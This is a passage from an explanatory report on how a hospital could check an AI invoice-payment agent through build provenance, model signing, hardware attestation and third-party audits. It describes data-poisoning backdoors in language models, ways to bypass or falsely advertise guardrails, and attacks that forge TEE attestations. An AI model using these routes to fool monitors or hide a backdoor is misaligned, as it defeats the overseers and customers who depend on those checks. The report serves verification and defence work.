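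If Larch supplied such a record with its agent, these fields would tell the hospital where the software came from:

| Field | What the hospital can learn | What it can compare the field with |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the package | Whether the record is about this package | The hash of the package Larch supplied |
| Builder | Which service ran the build | The service that Larch says it uses |
| Source repository | Which project the code came from | The project named in the contract |
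| Commit | Exactly which version of the code | The version that the auditor examined |
| Workflow and branch | Which scripted process made the package | Larch's normal release process |

The commit is probably the most useful of these, because it can connect the software to the four-month-old audit. If the auditor examined a different version, the hospital knows to ask what has changed. The record describes the package when it left the build service, so the hospital also needs evidence that the agent is running that package now. Hardware attestation is meant to provide that evidence.

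### A compromised build with a valid record

On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of TanStack, a widely used collection of JavaScript libraries, with valid provenance. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) reconstructs the attack:

1. An attacker proposed a change to TanStack's public code. One of the project's automatic workflows ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges, before anybody had accepted it.
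2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of reusable files that TanStack's release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the planted files. They read the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to sign and publish packages.

The attackers released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

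The provenance for the malicious TanStack packages named the expected build service, repository, and workflow on the main branch. The record was accurate because TanStack's real pipeline produced it while the attackers' code was running in the pipeline. A customer who checked those three details would have accepted the packages. Both workflow runs that published malicious packages had ended in failure, but the provenance didn't record this. SLSA notes that standard verification tools don't check for such failures, and that an alert on them would have revealed the attack within minutes.

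Several news reports stated that the packages had met Build L3. The SLSA project replied that the built-in provenance of npm, the registry that distributes them, reaches only L2, and that an L3 build service would have prevented this attack. The project has an interest in blaming the build service, but its argument is convincing because L3 explicitly forbids a build from planting files in a cache that another build will use or accessing the signing key. The project also concedes that the standard doesn't cover the unsafe workflow that let the attacker in. GitHub, the build service TanStack used, can reach L3 if developers call a shared workflow instead of writing their own, but then customers have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

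A second attack three weeks later would probably have succeeded even at L3. On 1 June, malware appeared in at least 32 packages from the software company Red Hat, again with valid provenance. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, traced it to an employee's compromised GitHub account. The attacker used the account to add malicious code to the source, bypassing review, and then started the normal build. Because the malware was already in the source code when the build began, the attack didn't require one build to interfere with another.

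The two attacks call for different defences. SLSA suggests that independent parties rebuild packages from the same source on their own machines. This would have exposed the TanStack packages, because their published source was clean and a rebuild from it would not have matched. It would not have exposed Red Hat's, because the rebuilders would have reproduced the malware from the malicious source. For those packages, the customer would have needed a signed record that somebody had reviewed the code change, which SLSA's separate standard for source code provides. The hospital is unlikely to check hundreds of packages itself. It might rely on a specialist that checks them and signs a single summary, but it would then have to trust the specialist.

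### Provenance for documents and models

C2PA, a standard from a group of technology and media companies, applies signed provenance to pictures, video and documents. The camera or program that creates a file attaches a signed record of how the file was made, including a hash of its content, and editing programs can add their own records. If a supplier's invoice had such a record, the hospital could check which program had produced the invoice and whether anyone had altered it since. A missing record would not be suspicious, because most files have none and many websites remove them from uploaded files.

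As with a build record, the weakness of a C2PA signature is that the device can sign something it should not. In September 2025, a photographer showed that the Nikon Z6III's multiple-exposure mode could take in an unsigned picture from another camera and put a valid signature on the result, without anyone having stolen Nikon's keys. Nikon suspended its C2PA service and revoked the certificates.

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released the first stable version of a tool for signing AI models. The tool hashes every file in the model and signs the list of hashes. If someone replaces the *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training, a later check against the signed list will fail. A *model card*, which is a developer's description of a model's training and intended use, doesn't provide such a check. Otsuka and colleagues point out that it offers no cryptographic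 guarantee that the model in operation is the one on the card.

A model signature doesn't show how the developer trained the model or what data they used. A developer could sign a record of the training too, but an outsider would find it hard to check. Rebuilding an ordinary software package to check its record may take minutes, but retraining a large model can cost millions and may not produce identical weights. Poisoned training data can also affect a model before anyone signs it. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included 250 planted documents. These documents made models of every size produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The experiment did not test whether poisoning could cause more complex behavior, such as paying a false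 invoice.

Still, Larch could download a signed model from a reputable developer without knowing that somebody had poisoned its training data. Larch would package the model through its normal build, at L3, and give the agent a valid certificate. The hospital would correctly identify the agent. It would also find that every signature matched, the software came from the right project, and nobody had changed a file since the developer signed the model, even though the model was compromised.

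## Can hardware show what an agent is running?

To find out whether Larch's server is running the package in the build record, the hospital needs evidence from a part of the server that Larch doesn't control. *Remote attestation* is a way to get that evidence, in which hardware signs a description of the software loaded on it and a distant party checks the description.

The hardware is often a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can sign a statement of what it is running. Intel's SGX isolates a single program. Newer designs, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, isolate a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), which leaves more room for AI software. Chip makers intend the isolation to hold even against the server's administrators.

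### From loading to checking

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the procedure for a program that answers requests. For Larch's invoice agent it would go like this:

1. The TEE loads the program and calculates a hash of it. This hash is the *measurement*.
2. The program receives an invoice (the input) and produces a payment instruction (the output).
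3. The program calculates a hash of the input and output together and hands it to the TEE.
4. The TEE puts this hash and the measurement into one document and signs it with a key that Larch's software cannot read.
5. The hospital checks the signature through a certificate chain that ends at a root key belonging to the chip maker or the cloud provider.
6. The hospital compares the measurement with the one it expects. It also calculates the hash of the invoice and instruction in its possession and compares that.

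A valid signature shows that Larch did not write the document itself, and a matching measurement shows that the expected program loaded. The check on the input and output depends on the measurement, because the TEE signs whatever hash the program gives it. The hospital can trust that hash only if it knows what the program's code does and has confirmed that this code was running. The document should also contain a number that the hospital has just chosen, so that Larch can't present an old document.

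Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, the RATS architecture document, divide this work among several roles:

| Role in RFC 9334 | What it does | Who might fill it here |
|---|---|---|
| Attester (the examined machine) | Produces evidence about itself | The server running Larch's agent |
| Endorser | Vouches that the machine can measure and sign reliably | The chip maker |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Larch, an auditor, or someone who rebuilt the code |
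| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the expected measurements | The hospital's IT department or an outside service |
| Relying Party | Acts on the verifier's result | The finance office |

The hospital can forward the machine's evidence to a verifier it chooses, which the document calls the background-check model. In the passport model, Larch's server gets a result from a verifier and shows it to each customer. This saves the customers work, but they all have to trust that verifier. The architecture lets one organisation fill several roles, so Larch could also run the verifier, and the hospital would then be relying on Larch's own claims again.

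A server loads more than one program. A small program in read-only memory starts the bootloader, which starts the operating system, which starts the agent. In Birkholz and colleagues' account, each stage measures the next before starting it. A malicious bootloader can't hide, because the previous stage has already recorded its hash. Many servers keep these hashes in a *trusted platform module* (TPM), usually a separate security chip, whose registers change in only one way while the machine is running:

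new value = hash of (old value, measurement of the next component)

As in a chained log, the final value depends on every component and on their order. But nothing measures the program in read-only memory, so the verifier has to trust what the manufacturer says about it.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

Jin and colleagues used attestation to prove a narrow claim about an agent, that a particular guardrail is running. A *guardrail* is a program that screens an agent's inputs, actions or replies. An operator can advertise one and then leave it switched off, and customers can't tell. The researchers put an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program and ran it on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's service for isolated programs. The service measured the wrapper before the operator's agent and its private instructions loaded, and all the agent's messages had to pass through the wrapper.

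The researchers then tampered with the system in three ways. Changing a line of the guardrail's code changed the measurement in all 10 trials. Changing a random byte of the attestation invalidated the signature in all 100 trials, and changing the agent's reply meant it no longer matched the signed hash in all 100. Hashes and signatures should detect these changes, so the trials mainly confirm that the researchers built the checks correctly, and none of them involved an attack on the hardware.

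Running in the enclave made replies and guardrail checks take 25 to 38% longer. Producing an attestation took another tenth of a second, and checking one took about 5 milliseconds. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a typical machine that could run the agent without an enclave. It cost more because the enclave has to hold the guardrail's whole software system in memory. The difference comes to about $130 a month, which an operator handling a hospital's payments could easily afford.

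A bigger problem is that the measurement left out the agent's model, GPT-5.1, which ran on its vendor's computers. One of the two guardrails also relied on a safety model, Llama Guard 3, that ran on an outside service. The attested code showed which service the wrapper would call for a safety verdict, but not which model produced it. Jin and colleagues say that users must decide for themselves whether to trust such services. Many agents get their model from a vendor in this way. In that case, attesting Larch's server would cover the harness, but anyone checking the agent would still have to rely on the vendor's word about the model.

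An operator can also study an open-source guardrail to find harmful requests it fails to block. Guardrails make mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them. A bug in the wrapper could let the unmeasured agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing only text instructions to load later, because they cannot run as code. They also warn against advertising their proof as proof of safety. Since each attestation covers one reply, the hospital would have to require one with every payment instruction.

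### Auditing code that stays secret

The hospital can calculate the expected measurement of an open-source program by building the program itself. Larch's code is private, so the hospital could only compare the measurement with a number that Larch supplies, and the number alone gives no clue to what the code does. An audit can give the number a meaning:

1. An auditor tests Larch's program and signs a statement that the program with this hash achieved this result.
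2. Larch runs the program in a TEE, which attests to the hash of what it loaded.
3. The hospital compares the two hashes. If they match, the audit result belongs to the program that is running.

The hospital never sees the code. The audit stops applying as soon as Larch changes anything. This protects the hospital from a swapped program, but even a harmless correction needs a new audit.

In this arrangement the auditor may still see Larch's code, and Larch may see the auditor's tests and prepare for them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep both secret. The TEE creates a pair of keys and attests that it did so. The developer encrypts the model's weights with the public key, and the auditor does the same with the tests. The TEE runs the tests on the model and releases only an attestation containing the score and the hashes of the model and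 the tests. This attestation goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the model, another TEE runs it only if its hash matches the audited one. Each reply comes with an attestation that links it to the model, the model's score and the customer's prompt.

Their prototype also ran on AWS Nitro, with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that has 8 billion parameters. Nitro enclaves offered no GPU (the kind of chip that usually runs AI models), and memory was short, so the researchers compressed the model. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The compressed model in the enclave got 51.4% of general-knowledge questions right, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The costs, for text that the researchers count in tokens (pieces of words), were:

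| Where the model ran | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| In an enclave, on an ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| On an ordinary processor, without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| On a GPU, without an enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The paper's introduction gives an overhead of 21.7 times compared with running on a GPU, but in these figures that comes only from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. The enclave roughly doubles the overhead, to about 48 times. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 300-token reply takes almost three minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps five times with GPUs that support attestation, but they did not build that version, and at the time such protection did not extend across several GPUs, which the largest models need. The score also covers only what the tests included.

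### Tying a logged action to a machine

Sokolov proposes binding each logged action to evidence about the machine that recorded it. He tried this on one workstation, with software that imitates a TPM chip. One register held a hash that stood in for the agent's model. The imitation chip produced a *quote*, a signed statement of its registers, which also covered the hash of an action record and a fresh number from the checker.

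| What Sokolov presented | Result |
|---|---|
| The expected registers and a fresh number | Attested |
| A different model hash in the register | Contested |
| An old quote in answer to a new number | Expired |
| A forged action record with a genuine quote | Rejected |

"Contested" is a helpful category because it separates a machine that fails the comparison from one whose evidence is missing or out of date. A log might show that a manager properly approved a payment while the quote shows that the wrong model handled it. The hospital would want to know this even if the payment was correct.

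The experiment shows that the components work together, but an imitation chip gives no protection against the operator who runs it. Sokolov tested each verdict once, with an invented record and a much simplified verifier. On a real server, somebody would also have to set up the machine to measure the model's files, and he notes that not every deployment does this. The quote would connect a result to a machine, but the hospital could not confirm the result by running the same model on the same invoice, because models usually choose their words partly at random.

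### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Cryptography can be used to check a model's output without relying on protected hardware. A *succinct proof* is a short mathematical proof that a particular program turned a particular input into a particular output. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that checking one typically takes much less work than repeating the computation. A *zero-knowledge proof* also hides chosen information, such as the model's weights, though people often use the name for succinct proofs in general. Nobody could forge such a proof by opening up a server, because it doesn't depend on a key inside a chip. But producing one is slow. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Schnabl and colleagues describe such methods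 as orders of magnitude slower than their own, which was already slow. Newer systems are probably faster, but the leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and an agent may call its model many times to process one invoice. The proof would also cover only the model's calculation, so it would still be valid if the harness gave the model a false invoice.

### Forged attestations in 2025

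TEEs are cheap by comparison, but in the autumn of 2025 two groups of researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat them with inexpensive equipment. They published three attacks:

| Attack | Cost of equipment | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX on servers with older (DDR4) memory |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory |
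| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with newer (DDR5) memory, and Nvidia's attestation for GPUs |

Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, and the other two from a group led by Georgia Tech and Purdue University. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains that targeting the newer memory made Intel's and AMD's latest products vulnerable, including the ones that Nvidia's GPU attestation relies on.

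In TEE.fail, Chuang, Seto and colleagues obtained a key that let them sign attestations as if they came from a genuine, fully updated Intel processor. They could then attest that any unprotected program was running in a TEE. They also passed Nvidia's check with an attestation from a different computer. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000, which may be why many people had dismissed it as a laboratory exercise.

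*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 overview by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, describes the extent of the failure. One forged attestation contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest trust rating. The researchers also used WireTap to join the test network of a blockchain called Secret, and received the secret value from which its machines derive their keys. WireTap took less than 45 minutes, and TEE.fail took about 15 minutes.

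A forger needs access to only one suitable server, which is the worst part for the hospital. Larch could buy a genuine server, extract its key, and use it to sign attestations for agents running elsewhere. The equipment costs under $1,000, which would not deter a dishonest operator that stood to gain £40,000 from the hospital's trust, although Larch would also need the server and someone with the skill to extract the key.

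### Whether physical access counts

The chip makers don't regard these attacks as flaws in their products. Intel said of WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption was never meant to stop an attacker with such access, as it had stated in 2021, and that it would not issue a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws). It pointed to an optional mode on newer processors that gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD likewise says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its reply to TEE.fail, that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the encryption with an update, so servers already in use will stay vulnerable.

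The security writer Bruce Schneier disagrees with the chip makers. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), he argues that physical access is exactly what these products are supposed to protect against, since they promise to separate whoever runs the chip from whoever controls the data. The companies did disclose the limit in their technical papers, but Schneier's objection is the stronger argument when the operator is the suspect, because the operator may own the server. A company that rents a protected machine from a large cloud provider and worries mainly about hackers and other tenants loses much less protection.

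The boundary is also less fixed than the replies to TEE.fail suggest. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access and falls outside the company's stated protection, but AMD released firmware updates against it in December 2025.

### Attacks by software alone in 2026

Two attacks on AMD processors in 2026 needed no physical access. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) demonstrates one, in which a malicious cloud provider could read and change the memory of a protected virtual machine and forge its attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time. It relied on the server's start-up firmware, which the cloud provider controls and AMD's own design treats as untrusted, so AMD could not rule the attack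 out of scope. AMD released updates in April for three generations of its processors.

An update helps the hospital only if the hospital can tell that a server has it. AMD derives each signing key from a secret in the chip and the firmware version, to stop a server with old firmware from signing as if it had the new version. In May, Shen and Qin extracted that secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026). Anyone who has the secret can calculate the key for every version. A Milan server with old firmware could therefore present a valid attestation that its firmware is fully updated, and a hospital that insisted on the latest version would accept it. Until AMD fixes this, the hospital would do better to insist on a different processor.

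### Finding out where the machine is

An ordinary attestation doesn't show where the server is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that a remote customer can't tell who hosts a protected machine, or whether an attestation was relayed from a machine elsewhere. It proposes linking the TEE's attestation to a TPM in the provider's server, so the customer has evidence of both the software and the data centre.

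Several other schemes have the owner of a machine vouch for it. Birkholz and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an owner could run its own endorser and vouch only for the devices it owns. Intel has since designed a Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a hosting company signs the identifiers of the processors it controls. The Ritual employee considers this the most important near-term development, but the tools had not shipped when the overview appeared. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes an organisational endorsement that would work across different makers' TEEs. An industry alliance also called Proof of Cloud sends human witnesses to confirm that a particular provider has particular machines in its possession, which is hard to do for thousands of processors.

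The large cloud providers differ in how much they already offer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares their standard services:

| Service | Whose signature the customer checks | Is there proof that the machine is the provider's? | What the customer cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | AWS | Yes | AWS's own system underneath the program |
| Microsoft Azure | Microsoft and the chip maker | Yes | Whether Microsoft's software layer matches the source code it has published |
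| Google Cloud | The chip maker | No | The source code of Google's firmware |

According to the overview, anyone could download the firmware that Google publishes, run it on a suitable server in a basement, and produce an attestation like one from a Google data centre. Google was reportedly working on a way to link attestations to its data centres. Nitro clearly identifies AWS, but it does not encrypt memory as Intel's and AMD's designs do, so it gives no protection against an AWS employee with access to the server. Schnabl and colleagues say their design resists physical attackers, partly because of memory encryption. If the overview is right about Nitro, that claim doesn't hold for their prototype.

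Blockchain networks have responded more bluntly, by restricting who may take part. Before the attacks, some let anyone with a valid attestation join. According to the overview, every network that published a response either already had further controls on operators or added them afterwards. A hospital could do much the same by accepting attestations only from a short list of hosting companies, or even a list of individual processors, an option Chuang and colleagues also mention. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which has TEEs build and audit private software, recommends a host with nothing to gain from deceiving either side. A developer that hosted its own audit could forge the certificate, and a dishonest host could steal the developer's code.

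Using hardware from several makers also helps, but only against forgery. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on different TEEs, so that each customer can choose which attestation to trust. Suppose an attacker has an independent 5% chance of controlling each of three TEEs. If the hospital requires matching results from all three, the attacker has only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being able to forge the audit. But storing the model's weights in three places raises the chance of a leak from 5% to 14%. The real risk of forgery is also higher than 1 in 8,000 because the TEEs' failures aren't independent, as TEE.fail showed by working on both Intel and AMD processors. Repetition suits an audit that ends in a score better than it suits everyday work, where two honest copies of an agent may word their replies differently.

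### Who the hospital has to trust

Even with these additions, the hospital can rely on a valid attestation only as far as it trusts three parties. One is the chip maker, which it relies on to keep its root keys secret, vouch only for genuine processors, and correct faults such as the one behind Fabricked. The hospital can't inspect the chip itself, only check the certificate chain.

Who has access to the server matters just as much. TEE.fail showed that anyone who can open the case can forge an attestation, and Fabricked showed the same for anyone who controls the start-up firmware on a server without AMD's update. An operator that owns its servers has both kinds of access. If Larch rents from a cloud provider, it is mostly the provider's staff who have that access, and they have little reason to forge an attestation for one of thousands of customers and a lot to lose if they do. But the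 hospital needs proof that the server is in that provider's data centre, and not every provider supplies it.

Who publishes the expected measurement also matters, though this is easier to overlook. A match shows that the server loaded the program whose measurement was published. If Larch publishes the measurement, it can publish the hash of a program that pays false invoices, and the attestation will still match. The hospital should therefore get the measurement from an auditor who has tested that exact program, or from someone who built it independently from source code that others have reviewed. If Larch both owns the server and publishes the measurement, the attestation gives the hospital little more evidence than the log of 500 tasks did.

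## What is a third-party audit certificate worth?

Hardware attestation can connect an audit to the exact program that is running, but it can't improve the audit. If the auditor barely tested the program, the hospital gets a reliable link to a poor report. The report Larch supplied is four months old. The hospital also needs to know what the auditor examined, how closely, and who paid for the work.

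### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

Many American companies ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report. The supplier describes its system and lists its *controls*, the measures it takes to keep the system secure, such as requiring a second developer to approve every code change. A licensed accounting firm then examines the controls and signs an opinion on them, under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the supplier can add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity. Processing integrity concerns whether the system handles data completely and accurately, which comes closest to what the hospital wants to know about an agent that pays invoices.

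In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked throughout a period, usually three to twelve months. To test the rule about code changes, a Type II auditor would pick some of the changes from that period and check whether each one was approved. Like the hospital's sample of log entries, this sample can miss unapproved changes. If one change in 20 went through without approval, a random sample of 25 would include none of those about 28% of the time.

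ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in 2023, for how an organisation manages its AI systems. It requires the organisation to assign responsibility for them, assess their risks and correct problems. A certification body checks that the organisation does this and signs a certificate. Customers usually see only the certificate, which names the organisation and the activities it covers. A SOC 2 Type II report, by contrast, lists each test and its result. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show that Larch has a procedure for finding its agent's mistakes, but not how many mistakes the agent makes.

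| Document | Who signs it | What it covers | Typical evidence | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | An accounting firm | The design of the listed controls | Policies and system settings | One date |
| SOC 2 Type II | An accounting firm | The design and operation of the listed controls | Samples of records | Usually 3 to 12 months |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The organisation's procedures for managing AI | Documents, interviews and samples of records | Usually 3 years, with yearly checks |

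### Does the report cover the agent?

Suppose that Larch's report is a SOC 2 Type II with a clean opinion. The opinion applies only to the system that Larch described, so the hospital should read the description first. These invented extracts show how little a clean report might cover:

| Part of the report | What Larch's report contains | What follows for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| System description | Office network, staff accounts and customer database | The auditor did not examine the invoice agent |
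| Categories | Security only | The auditor did not consider whether payments were accurate |
| Excluded suppliers | The cloud host and the model's vendor | The hospital needs separate evidence about both |
| Customers' duties | Customers must review payments above £10,000 | Larch's controls assume that the hospital does this |
| Tests and results | 40 tests, with one exception: two former employees kept their accounts for a month | The hospital should ask what those accounts could reach |

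The SOC 2 report might be entirely accurate about Larch locking its laptops, training its staff and checking their backgrounds, and Larch could still run an agent that pays some invoices twice. An operator with a bad agent could get such a report almost as easily as one with a good agent, so its likelihood ratio as evidence about the agent is close to 1. It is better evidence about whether Larch would keep the hospital's data safe, which is SOC 2's main purpose.

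Even a report that includes the agent would mostly describe the controls around it. The auditor might confirm that only two people can change the agent's instructions and that someone reviews large payments. To find out how often the agent pays the wrong amount, somebody has to give it invoices and count the errors. The hospital should look for that test in the report and, if it is missing, ask Larch to commission one.

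### The allegations against Delve

Reading the report carefully only helps if the auditor did the work. Delve, a start-up in San Francisco, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar certificates. In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused it of selling fake ones. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that the company gave its customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that had never happened, and that they only had to click to accept it. It also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms then signed them. More than 99% of Delve's customers over six months allegedly went through the same two firms.

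If so, this would break the basic rule of a SOC 2 audit, that whoever helps put the controls in place can't also judge whether they work. DeepDelver says the evidence includes audit reports that Delve exposed through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. Blasting News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026) reports the allegation that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were almost identical, apart from the customer's name, logo and signature.

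Delve denies the allegations. It says it collects information for independent, accredited auditors, whom its customers are free to choose, and doesn't issue reports itself. It describes the ready-made material as templates. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the claims "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to the compliance site Infinity Compliance. The founders later said somebody had bought Delve's service under false pretences, taken internal data and used it for a smear campaign. They described the published material as a mix of fabricated claims, "cherry-picked screenshots" and data out of context, according to a TechCrunch article that Observatorio Global UDLAP republished.

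Similar reports don't prove fraud by themselves, because auditors reuse standard wording and customers of one platform will have many of the same controls. But a shared template for controls wouldn't explain why hundreds of companies had the same system description or the same exceptions. A customer who saw only one of the reports could not have noticed the pattern. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests asking whether an auditor's findings make sense, since zero incidents across hundreds of organisations should raise questions.

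Delve's backers distanced themselves from it. The investment firm Insight Partners removed an article praising the company. Y Combinator, a start-up programme, asked Delve to leave, and Y Combinator's chief executive cited a breakdown of trust, Hills reported for the site Villpress. Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar said that the two had parted ways. These actions are not findings by a court or a regulator, and the allegations were still in dispute when Y Combinator acted.

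It is also unclear how many AI products relied on these reports. DeepDelver names several AI companies as Delve customers, including Lovable, Bland and Cluely. Lovable has said it is not a customer, which leaves open whether it used to be one.

If the allegations are true, checking the signatures on the reports would not have helped anyone, because real audit firms signed them. The firms had agreed to sign for work they had not done, so nobody needed to steal a key or break into a processor. An outsider can verify a signature in milliseconds, but has to repeat at least part of an audit to find out whether it took place.

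Two details in DeepDelver's account could have warned a buyer. Delve allegedly said that none of its customers had ever failed an audit, and a pass that everyone gets is worthless as evidence. The price was also suspiciously low. DeepDelver says Delve first asked for $15,000 and eventually accepted $6,000, which included a second certificate and a 200-hour penetration test (an attempt to break into the customer's systems). Even if the whole $6,000 had paid for the penetration test, the rate would have been $30 an hour.

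### Changing who pays the auditor

Researchers measured a similar problem with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required the factories most likely to pollute to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent readings to the state regulator. The rules already included safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

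But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, though a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors could offer the lower price only by skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. They left about half of the plants under the old rules and made four changes for the others:

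1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew about these *back-checks* but not which readings the engineers would choose.
4. In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more, with fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks.

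Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The results differed most clearly from the audits for particulate matter, the soot and dust from boilers. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Auditors had also put 73% of the plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the back-checks found only 19%. Auditors were apparently inventing figures that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

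Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported readings as within the limit 18 percentage points less often under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest firms.

The results also show roughly how much a pass was worth. If auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit, they passed about 65% of over-limit readings under the old rules and about 14% under the new system. A pass therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 under the old rules and about 7 under the new system. Someone who was 50% sure that a reading was within the limit would become 61% sure after a pass under the old rules and 88% sure after one under the new system. Both ratios would be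 lower if auditors had also failed some readings within the limit.

The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of changing only who pays. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and back-checks would be less effective if a lenient auditor could expect more business from other plants. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second. This is some evidence about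 the bonus's separate effect, but the comparison wasn't randomised, so something else could have caused the jump.

Auditors in the new system still filed some false reports. For particulate matter, they put 39% of plants just under the limit, while the back-checks put 14% there. The researchers warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. One important difference with AI audits is that an agent may handle the same invoice differently on a second attempt, whereas an engineer can measure a chimney again ten days later with the same equipment. A back-check on an agent would therefore have to compare error rates over many invoices. That seems feasible for payments, but harder for an auditor's opinion on whether a company takes safety seriously.

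### New rules for AI auditors

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require large AI developers to have annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York already required developers to publish safety information. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the new law as part of a shift away from relying on developers' own accounts.

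The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers of the most advanced models if they had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The auditor must be an independent third party, but the developer hires it, much as the plants in Gujarat hired theirs under the old rules. A $1 million penalty is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so it may deter developers less than publicity about a violation would.

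Larch is far too small for the Illinois act to cover, but the vendor of its model might be large enough. If so, the hospital could learn from the audit whether the vendor had complied with the act. The hospital would still need someone to test the invoice agent.

California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing in 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 establishes how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. AB 1405 has more specific rules on independence. According to CalMatters' summary of the June version, auditors may not negotiate for or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. They also may not carry out an audit if they have a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

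These rules would stop an auditor from owning shares in Larch, but they presumably allow Larch to choose the auditor and pay an ordinary fee. The main penalties are removal from the registry and referral to the state's attorney general. Gujarat could also remove auditors who filed false reports, but the threat had little effect while nobody was repeating their readings. California's version may work better because a state agency can investigate and auditors are barred from retaliating against employees who report wrongdoing. An employee who knows that their firm skipped its tests could expose a false report that customers cannot detect.

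### Levels of assurance

Two auditors can both be honest and independent and still do very different amounts of work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, to show how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer can support. The costs are their own loose estimates:

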